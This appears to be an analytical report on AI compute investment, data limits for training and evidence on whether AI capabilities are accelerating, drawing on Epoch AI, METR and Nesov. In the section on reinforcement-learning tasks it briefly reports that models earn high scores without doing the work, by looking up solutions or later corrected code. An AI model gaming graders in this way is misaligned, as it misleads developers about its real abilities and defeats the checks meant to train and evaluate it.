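Some companies are not waiting for each stage to pay off before committing to the next. At the end of September 2026, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, and by November the cloud industry's order backlog had reached $2.5 trillion, up from about $2 trillion three months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026). Such large commitments give suppliers a reason to start building before anyone knows the returns. Lenders are more careful, and the investors behind Anthropic's TPU systems plan to release their money in about 16 instalments as the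 equipment arrives. Edelman and Ho predicted investment in stages, but these stages are a few weeks apart and involve far less than a tenfold increase.

Caution can also be expensive. Anthropic's Dario Amodei complained in December 2025 that some players were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, and said two months later that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some others. Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic had underestimated the growth of demand. By the third quarter it was buying $5 billion of short-term compute, which Rijo says turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

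There are also physical delays. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 capex by $5 billion, or 3% of its budget, because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. This one case is weak evidence of a trend. The evidence so far is consistent with longer lead times across the industry, but it doesn't yet show how much they slow the industry down.

### Demand for tokens and the chips to serve it

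Investors would have less reason to wait if they could count on buyers for every new chip. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold.

To estimate supply, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla imagined that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI compute, were running one large open model, Kimi K2.6. They worked out how fast the chips could do the arithmetic and move the data, assumed that each user wants at least 35 tokens a second, and corrected the result using 111 real tests of a nearly identical model. They calculated that the chips could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests, with 8,000 tokens of input for each 1,000 of output, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000 tokens of input,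 as in long coding sessions.

The growth rate of 3.4 times a year is based on the chips' total arithmetic speed. Their memory bandwidth is growing faster, at 4.1 times a year, but in the long run the slower rate limits overall growth.

Demand is much harder to measure. Google's token count has grown roughly tenfold a year, and so has an estimate for all providers by the research firm Exponential View. To check the level of demand separately, Emberson and Sevilla assumed that every software engineer who uses AI daily would use as much as engineers at Meta or Apple reportedly do. They estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second.

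With these growth rates, demand gains on supply by a factor of 10/3.4, or 2.9, each year. The time until it catches up is

ln(supply / demand) / ln 2.9

| Supply, tokens per second | Demand, tokens per second | Time until demand catches up, from the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 200 million | about 4 years |
| 20 billion | 4 billion | 1½ years |
| 500 million | 200 million | 10 months |
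| 500 million | 4 billion | already short |

The estimate is therefore consistent with a shortage that began in 2025 or one that won't begin until around 2030. It also leaves out most of the world's other chips and the time chips spend on training.

A deeper problem with the tenfold growth figure is that Google's count and Exponential View's estimate cover tokens that providers actually produced, so the providers must have had enough chips to produce them. If hardware capacity grew only 3.4-fold, then smaller models, better software or fuller use of the chips must account for the rest. Emberson and Sevilla suggest that efficiency gains may have enabled the growth. They want to compare supply with demand for a model of fixed size at a fixed price, but nobody measures that directly.

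Prices and queues are better evidence of a shortage. GPU rental prices have risen, Anthropic has reduced its users' quotas at peak hours, and Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply. Yet Epoch AI found in September that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. The price of an hour of chip time can rise while the price of AI falls if each hour does far more useful work.

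### Does scarcity help or hurt training?

High prices have attracted investment, as expected. But when Nvidia's growth depends on the parts it can get, extra spending raises the price of existing chips before it produces new ones. In the meantime, laboratories have to divide the chips they have between customers and research.

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on research and training compute at $4.1 billion and its spending on compute for serving customers at about $2.7 billion, a split of 60 to 40. Suppose a laboratory starts with that split and quadruples its total compute every year, while the compute it needs for customers grows sixfold each year. Its total compute rises from 1 unit to 4 and then 16, and the compute used for customers rises from 0.4 units to 2.4 and then 14.4. That leaves research with 0.6 units at first, 1.6 after one year and 1.6 after two, so research compute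 stops growing in the second year even though total compute quadruples again.

A laboratory would probably raise prices or turn customers away before it let that happen, since better models bring in next year's revenue. OpenAI, at least, has planned for far more research. OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic's Finances Ahead of Their IPOs* reports that it expected to spend $121 billion on research compute in 2028 and burn $85 billion of cash that year. Customers also help pay for research. Anthropic kept about 40 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2025 after paying for the compute that served its customers. It would have needed about $10 billion of revenue to cover that year's research compute from this margin, but it had $4.5 billion. At its 2026 revenue, the same margin would pay for several times the 2025 research budget. Serving customers while compute is scarce can therefore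 leave less for training in the short run but fund more of it later, if suppliers can produce enough chips.

### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* (Vladimir Nesov, 2025) makes the most direct argument that money will run out. It compares the roughly 24,000 A100 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The speed of the largest training system would rise about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Performance per dollar grows only about 1.4-fold a year, so the rest of the growth has to come from higher spending.

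A leading system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and Nesov estimated $22 billion to $28 billion for Abilene, an increase of about 2.35 times a year. The same trend leads to $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which "probably can't actually happen" unless AI has become far more capable by then. If budgets stop growing, training systems improve only as fast as performance per dollar. The 2,000-fold increase that took six years, from 2022 to 2028, would then take another 22. (Nesov also expects a shortage of text to train on, which is a separate argument.)

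At the more recent rate of 49% a year, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 19 years. Commenters on the post suggested reasons the slowdown might be milder. One said Nvidia's profit margins would shrink, but Nesov calculated that removing every avoidable margin would save less than three years. Another expected chip production to keep growing by about 30% a year and chip efficiency by 20%. Nesov accepted a combined rate of about 1.55 times a year as plausible, still far below the boom's 3.55. A third thought AI progress would visibly slow only two or three years after compute growth did, because researchers need time to make full use of the systems they already have.

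The strongest reply to Nesov's forecast concerns revenue, because the forecast was always conditional on AI not becoming a transformative commercial success. In the discussion, Nesov estimated that a technology company can expect to earn about $100 billion a year from something mildly useful to everyone, and thought the winning AI companies might stay near that level for a while if AI didn't get much better. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion a year in August 2026, little more than a year after the discussion.

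Nesov assumes that a company can put two years of capital spending into one training system, so a $770 billion system in 2030 would require $385 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 1.5-fold a year to reach that level by the third quarter of 2030, or 1.8-fold if the company could devote only half its revenue to the system. Both rates are far below those of 2024 to 2026, so the 2030 system no longer looks out of reach. But they are still high for a company of Anthropic's size. Technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely even double it in a year, according to You and Bye.

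When costs grow 2.35-fold a year, ten times as much revenue postpones Nesov's limit by only 2.7 years. After the $770 billion system of 2030, the trend would require one costing $4.3 trillion in 2032 and $23 trillion in 2034. Once the leading laboratories can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips, total AI capex would have to grow 2.7-fold a year to keep their compute growing fourfold a year, assuming performance per dollar improves by 49% annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, capex would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of world output.

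## Is there enough data to use the compute?

A developer with the money and chips for a giant training system also needs enough data to train on. A data shortage reduces how much a model learns from the compute. The developer can still perform as many FLOP, because chips run just as fast on poor or repeated data as on good data.

### How much data a training run needs

Before 2022, developers mostly used extra compute to train larger models on about the same amount of data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They then used Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion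 tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with Gopher's 60%.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, training takes *C* ≈ 6*ND* operations, so setting *D* = 20*N* gives

*D* ≈ √(20*C* / 6)

so the data needed grows with the square root of compute. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 58 trillion tokens, and one of 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 580 trillion. When compute grows fivefold a year, data has to grow only 2.2-fold.

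Developers now depart from the rule, usually by using more data. Training is not their only cost, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) points out, and a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio. The 70-billion-parameter version exceeded it about tenfold, and the largest models generally exceed it by less because overtraining them costs so much. With *τ* tokens per parameter, the formula becomes

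*D* ≈ √(*τC* / 6)

so five times the usual ratio requires 2.2 times the data for the same compute.

### How much text there is

The best-known estimate of the supply comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?* They put Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. Multiplying these out gives about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each input, they reached a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. (The summary of Epoch AI's 2024 study gives the figure as 500 trillion "words", but its calculations use tokens, which average about 0.8 words each.)

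Epoch AI expects the indexed web to grow by 50% by 2030, or about 7% a year. Much of the text is low quality, and Villalobos and colleagues thought developers could use only 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without seriously harming their models. But developers can train on the good text several times. Keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and training on each three times gives about 300 trillion, which is roughly Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the effective stock.

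The forecast was that the largest training runs would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, when a run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If developers overtrained models fivefold, this would happen about a year sooner. An earlier version of the forecast had high-quality text running out in 2026, according to Fortune (2024). The date moved because carefully filtered web text worked well and training on the same text more than once proved useful.

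GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute suggests that the median was slightly early. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use about 53 times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra. If training compute grows fivefold a year from September 2026, it would reach that level in early 2029.

Images and video could add to the supply. Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, or some 400 trillion tokens at 22 tokens per image or second. Adding these to a supply of 500 trillion tokens gives 1.8 times as much data, enough for about three times the compute. Epoch AI thought images and video might allow training runs ten times as large, but that requires about three times as much data. It is also uncertain how much a model learns about language or reasoning from video. Private messages and closed social platforms hold perhaps two quadrillion more tokens, but using them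 would violate users' privacy, and no single developer could get them all.

After allowing for such uncertainties, Epoch AI estimated the usable supply in 2030 at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. The range is wide because it includes generous assumptions about video and repetition. If compute grows fivefold a year from Astra, the largest run would exhaust the low estimate in 2029 and the high estimate around 2034. Each doubling of the data supports four times the compute, which postpones the limit by about ten months at that growth rate, or seven months if compute grows tenfold a year.

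### Nesov's argument about sparse models

*Slowdown After 2028* argues that the limit is closer than the Chinchilla rule implies. Many leading models are now mixtures of experts. These divide part of the network into many "experts" and send each token through only a few of them, so most of the model's parameters are inactive at any moment. Training compute depends on the active parameters, *N*ₐ:

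*C* ≈ 6*N*ₐ*D*

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared models with different shares of inactive parameters. For a fixed amount of compute, the best sparse models had more parameters in total but fewer active ones. Each token therefore took less compute to process, so the same total compute covered more tokens.

From their results, Nesov estimates that a model with one-eighth of its parameters active needs three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, which uses all of them. With one thirty-second active, it needs six times as many. Nesov multiplies these factors by 40 tokens per parameter, the best ratio that Meta measured for its largest dense Llama 3 model. The table applies the formula to each ratio, with data in trillions of tokens.

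| Tokens per active parameter | Data at 10²⁷ FLOP | Data at 10²⁹ FLOP | Compute that needs 500 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla) | 58 | 580 | 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 40 (Llama 3) | 82 | 820 | 3.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 120 (one-eighth active) | 140 | 1,400 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 240 (one thirty-second active) | 200 | 2,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

At fivefold growth, the limit arrives about a year and a half earlier in the last row than in the first. Nesov calculates that a 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP run in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion tokens at the sparsest setting. The two largest datasets disclosed by mid-2025 had 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens.

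The direction of the effect is well supported. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) also found that greater sparsity lowers the best number of active parameters at every compute budget it tested. The sizes of Nesov's factors are less certain, because Nesov's run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP is 500 million times as large as Abnar and colleagues' main example, a run of 10²⁰ FLOP. Abnar and colleagues also found that when memory limits a model's total size, the best sparsity falls as compute grows, so developers of the largest models may need less data than the last row suggests.

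### What extra compute is worth without extra data

Nesov's ratios describe the best way to spend compute. A developer who is short of data can spend it less well, by making the model larger. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, shows how quickly the returns fall:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Model size and data should grow equally only if α and β are equal, and the measured value is close to 1/3.

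Suppose a developer has the best balance of the two, which makes the last two terms equal, when the data run out. The developer then multiplies compute by *k* and spends it all on a larger model. The *N* term shrinks by a factor of *k*^(1/3), but the *D* term stays the same. With enough data, both would have shrunk by *k*^(1/6). Comparing the two cases gives the amount of well-supplied compute that would have reached the same loss:

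useful gain = (2 / (1 + *k*^(−1/3)))⁶

| Years of fivefold growth after data run out | Gain in compute | Useful gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5× | 4× |
| 2 | 25× | 11× |
| 3 | 125× | 21× |
| 4 | 625× | 33× |
| No limit | infinite | 64× |

The first year without new data reduces the useful gain only slightly. By the fourth year, multiplying compute by five raises useful compute only about 1.5 times. The ceiling of 64 depends on the exponents and would be 32 if both were 0.4. Very large models can also memorise a small dataset instead of learning general patterns, which would lower the useful gain further.

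### Repeating the data

The cheapest remedy is to train on the same text again. For several years, developers relied on a 2023 result that up to four passes, or epochs, are nearly as good as fresh text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this more directly by comparing each repeated run with runs on new text. In the second epoch, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half after about

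2.7 × *τ*^0.24

epochs, where *τ* is again the number of training tokens per parameter, this time counting repeats. That comes to between five and six epochs at the Chinchilla ratio and about ten at 240 tokens per parameter.

If repeated data is worth half as much as new data, training for five and a half epochs makes a dataset count as 3.25 times its size, which is enough for about ten times the compute. That covers about a year and a half of compute growth at fivefold a year, but the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues already includes most of this gain. Repeating the data further can increase loss. With 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted curves reach their lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that, more compute raises the predicted loss, whether the developer uses it for a larger model or for more epochs.

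Ten epochs would help Nesov's sparse models considerably, but Chai and Xiong tested dense models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that sparse models tolerate repetition less well. The smallest dense models could repeat data eight times with little harm. Repetition began to harm sparse models with the same number of active parameters at four repetitions, and they fell behind the dense ones at 32. The damage depended on total parameters, and sparse models have more of these for the same number of active parameters. Nesov suggested that repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times might "somewhat work" for the run that needs 1,400 trillion, but these results make that look optimistic under ordinary training methods.

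Better methods recover some of the loss. Jha and colleagues used strong dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, to make sparse models outperform dense ones even at 64 repetitions, though no method matched fresh data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) combined repetition with much stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, and averaged the predictions of many separately trained models. They estimated that with unlimited compute this would match the standard method trained on 5.2 times as much data. A single model trained to imitate the averaged predictions of eight models of its own size kept 83% of the benefit of averaging, so the final system need not take much compute to run.

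Assuming unlimited compute is generous, and even unlimited compute would take time to use. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that the best results can require an impractical number of training steps, which must run one after another. All these experiments are also small. Kim and colleagues' headline result uses 200 million tokens, and Jha and colleagues' largest model has 8.5 billion parameters. Finally, a model can't learn anything from repeated text that the original text leaves out.

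### Synthetic data

AI systems can write far more text than people have written. Emberson and Sevilla's lower estimate is that Nvidia's newest chips could produce 500 million tokens a second, or about 16 quadrillion a year, which is 30 times the size of the indexed web. The difficulty is making the text good enough that training on it produces a better model than the one that wrote it.

One way is to let the old model think for longer. In 2024, Epoch AI considered a generator trained with a tenth of the new model's compute, and assumed that step-by-step reasoning makes its output as good as that of a model trained with ten times more. Under the Chinchilla rule, the generator has *N*/√10 parameters. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and the reasoning multiplies that by ten, so generating the whole dataset costs

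10 × 2 × (*N*/√10) × *D* ≈ 6.3*ND*

which is about as much as training the new model. Synthetic data would then double the compute needed. Epoch AI called the calculation very speculative, since nobody had shown that the technique worked for training a leading model from the start.

Another way to get more data is to have a model generate many answers and keep the good ones. This works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Where checking is unreliable, some wrong answers are kept, and more compute helps less and less. Models trained repeatedly on their own output can also lose the variety of human writing, a problem researchers call model collapse.

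Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) reports that purely synthetic data still often underperforms mixtures that include human data. Forethought also expects data quality to become harder to improve. So far, developers have mostly drawn on skills people already have, for example by paying former investment bankers to demonstrate how they build financial models. Once AI surpasses the best human examples, it will have to produce better ones itself. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it, partly because checking an answer to a hard problem is easier than finding one.

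Synthetic text helps least when the missing information is about the world. A model can write a million pages about a factory, but if nobody has recorded how its machines behave, the pages won't contain that knowledge.

### Tasks with automatic graders

Reinforcement learning trains a model on tasks instead of text. A grader, such as a set of software tests, scores the model's attempts at each task, and training reinforces the successful ones. The model's own attempts provide the data, so more compute produces more data. Suitable tasks and reliable graders still have to come from outside.

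Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who make or use these tasks and reported that most cost $200 to $2,000 each. The startup Mechanize estimates that training on one task uses about $2,400 of compute. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on environments, the simulated software in which models attempt the tasks. If $1 billion were spent entirely on tasks, it would buy 500,000 to 5 million of them, and training on them would use $1.2 billion to $12 billion of compute. A leading laboratory can therefore afford enough tasks to use a great deal of compute.

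Quality is harder to buy than quantity. A model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail or all succeed, because the training method relies on differences between attempts. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%. At 2%, the model has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. As models improve, their existing tasks become too easy and must be replaced with harder ones.

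Models also find ways to earn a high score without doing the work, such as looking up the solution or finding the corrected code in a project's later history. Makers need many rounds of revision to prevent this, and interviewees named quality control at scale as the main bottleneck. Finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work.

The first training tasks were in mathematics and programming because these are easy to grade. The number of office tasks, such as filing expense reports or building spreadsheets in copies of commercial software, is growing quickly. But even in programming, passing the tests doesn't show that the design is good. Research judgement is even harder to grade, and so is anything whose results take years to appear. Forethought finds that skills learned this way still transfer only to a limited extent, so developers may have to build tasks for most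 parts of a job they want to automate.

In 2025, Nesov doubted that this kind of training created new abilities. A study published that year found that the training made models more likely to succeed on the first attempt, but that the original model solved more problems when both had enough attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the test. That suggested the training was only bringing out what the model could already do. One commenter replied that progress could still continue if developers trained a better starting model on the improved model's checked answers and then repeated the process.

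Later results suggest a larger role for reinforcement learning. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes major capability gains in the second half of 2025 to increased spending on reinforcement learning. AI has since progressed fastest on tasks that a computer can check.

### Where the compute goes

Data limits are already changing how developers use compute. Forethought judges that shortages of data, in both quantity and quality, have somewhat reduced the gains from larger training runs on text, while reinforcement learning kept overall progress going in 2025. A developer without enough good text to use all its chips can also use them to generate synthetic data, run experiments or serve customers. A data shortage is therefore unlikely to stop compute growth directly. It lowers the returns on training with text and shifts compute to other uses, and growth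 would stop only if the returns on those uses also became too low to attract investors.

Accelerating growth would make the redirection harder. Text, video and repetition can each expand the data supply by only a limited factor, and faster growth would reach those limits sooner. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed stock, but if compute per task stays the same, the number of tasks has to grow as fast as total compute. A tenfold increase in compute in a year would then require ten times as many good tasks, and the industry already struggles to check the ones it makes. Developers could instead use more compute per task, with diminishing returns, or have AI systems write and check the tasks.

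## Have AI capabilities accelerated?

On most measures that go back far enough, AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024 than before, although growth in frontier compute has not sped up. Most of the evidence fits a single acceleration, around when developers began releasing reasoning models. Scores from late 2026 may show another, but there are very few of them.

### Eight curves for four records

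In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability for acceleration. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The other two were indices that Epoch AI built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a benchmark on which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each record. In the table, *y* is the score and *t* is time in years. The last column gives each curve's jerk.

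| Curve | Formula for *y* | Rate of progress | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | constant | zero |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | a different constant for each group | zero along each line |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two that join at a breakpoint | changes at most once | zero except at the breakpoint |
| Line with a logarithmic term | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | rises more and more slowly | negative |
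| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | rises by the same amount each year | zero |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | rises without limit | positive only if *p* is above 2 |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | rises by the same percentage each year | positive |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | reaches infinity at a fixed date | positive |

Only the last three can have lasting positive jerk. A capability index could follow the quadratic and accelerate for decades with no jerk.

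A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to an early part of the record, with at least four or five scores, and compared its predictions with later scores. It then added the next score and repeated the process until it reached the end of the record. Epoch AI had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. To test how stable each ranking was, it left out one score at a time, or a tenth of the record where it used daily data. A curve counted among the best if it beat the leader in at least 5% of those trials.

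More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so in one version of the data Epoch AI drew straight lines between record-setting models and used each day's value from those lines. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions it tried.

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up, rather than following a single straight line from 2023 onward. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models did best across these three measures. Reasoning models scored higher as soon as they appeared, and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, the single line forecast best.

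Epoch AI chose the two groups after reasoning models had turned out to matter, which gives the split an advantage over the other curves. "Reasoning" may also be the wrong name for the cause. Within a few months, developers let models use more compute for each answer, trained them more with reinforcement learning, and had them write out intermediate steps. The test cannot separate the effects of these changes.

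### One bend or a rising rate

In an update based on scores available on 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and by 14 for reasoning models. On that record, progress sped up once and then held a steady pace. The jerk would continue only if more and larger changes of pace followed.

The date of the bend is uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. If the bend really came in April, reasoning models can't have started it, because OpenAI released the first ones five months later. But the analysis used scores going back to December 2021, and those from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

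On each metric, several of the other accelerating curves forecast about as well as the split, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. These curves stay close together throughout the record. Suppose the ECI's pace rose steadily instead of in one jump, passing 6 points a year at the middle of the non-reasoning record and 14 at the middle of the reasoning record. The pace would then rise by 5.8 points a year each year, reaching 19 points a year by June 2026.

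If both forecasts start from the same score in June, this quadratic would be less than 3 points above the straight line by November 2026. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model at that date is almost 10 points wide. By June 2028, however, the forecasts would be 21 points apart, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Progress may have accelerated further among the reasoning models. Thirteen of them set an ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026. A line through the first seven records, ending with GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, rises by about 13 points a year. A line through the records from GPT-5 Pro onward rises by about 18. But if the split is at GPT-5, two months earlier, the rates are 14 and 17. Most of the scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, so a modest second acceleration is possible but hard to confirm.

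### METR's time horizon

METR's record starts in 2019, so it covers a longer period than the ECI. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks first, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. The horizon does not count the agents' working time, which is usually several times shorter than people's.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write out the curve that METR originally fitted to each agent's results:

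ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*. At the 50% horizon both sides are zero, so the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). If *β* stays the same, the horizon doubles each time *α* rises by *β*, so a steady rise in *α* produces exponential growth. METR does not use release dates in this fit, so the method does not force the trend to be exponential.

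In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The table shows the doubling times estimated with each set.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
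|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

(METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the revised figure since 2019 includes old estimates for them.)

Doubling times get shorter down each column. Super-exponential growth would produce this pattern, but so would a single speedup around 2024, because a later starting date leaves out more of the slow period.

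The revised tasks alone also made the trend steeper, because they lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Estimates for single years also suggest shorter doubling times. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. These figures come from the original tasks, and the 2025 figure covers less than eight months.

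Nguyen and Fithian give a reason for caution about the period around 2024. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time people need to do it. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

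The best models crossed most of this flat stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes. Steady progress would have looked like a speed-up during that time. The flat stretch can't be the whole explanation, because the horizon kept growing quickly afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, so the horizon had doubled about every 113 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

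Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. If every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain times, and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

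METR would be underestimating recent growth if it gave the hardest tasks to the most skilled people, because those tasks would seem shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The ECI gives similar doubling times. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that relates their capability scale to time horizons. By that formula, a gain of 6 ECI points a year corresponds to time horizons doubling about every nine months, and a gain of 14 points a year to doubling about every four months. The agreement is only a partial check, because they fitted the formula to METR's data.

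### Should horizons grow faster than exponentially?

Some people expect growth in time horizons to become super-exponential even if underlying progress is steady. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd summarises their reasoning. A task that takes weeks requires planning, and noticing and correcting mistakes. An agent that has learned these general skills should be able to use them on a task that takes months, so each doubling should be easier than the last.

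A simple model shows what this argument requires. Suppose that an agent makes serious mistakes at a constant rate *r* for each hour of human work in the task, and that it catches a share *c* of them in time. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is e^(−*r*(1 − *c*)*t*), so its 50% horizon is

ln 2 / (*r*(1 − *c*))

If *c* rises from 80% to 85%, 90% and 95% in successive years, the horizon grows by a third, then by half, and then doubles. When the agent catches every mistake, the horizon becomes infinite. But if the agent halves the share of mistakes it misses each year, the horizon doubles every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. The argument therefore assumes that *c* keeps rising by equal steps as it nears 100%, though each step may well be harder than the one before.

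It also assumes that long tasks need the same skills as short ones. A commenter on Todd's article doubts this. A junior software developer who can complete a major feature in a few weeks can't necessarily plan a million-line project over several years as well as a senior developer. If longer tasks keep requiring new skills, such as judging which design will still work in two years, the doublings may not get easier.

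Early results did not favour the super-exponential forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's results for GPT-5, which had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Another user replied that the *AI 2027* curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. According to Todd, Claude Opus 4.6 still had an 80% horizon of only about one hour in February 2026. This is strong evidence against that curve, but a slower super-exponential could still fit.

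Todd estimated from other benchmarks that Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos, would have a time horizon of about 6 hours at 80% success and 40 hours at 50%. METR's tasks could not properly test the 40-hour figure, because the longest task took people about 30 hours and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expected to take at least eight hours, and estimated the times for the rest. The horizon's growth might therefore have become super-exponential at the point when METR could no longer measure it reliably.

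METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some capabilities as still growing exponentially. By its account, progress remained very fast on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but growth did not clearly become super-exponential.

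### A record score in November 2026

The ECI provides the most recent sign of a speed-up. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra in September. Bogaart and colleagues note that the score is above the trend for earlier reasoning models, but call it "just one data point".

The trend line passes through 168 that week, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174. If the trend had not changed, a record-setting model would have had roughly a 1-in-20 chance of scoring that high. But reasoning models set about seven ECI records a year, and the chance that at least one of seven independent scores from an unchanged trend would be that high is about 30%.

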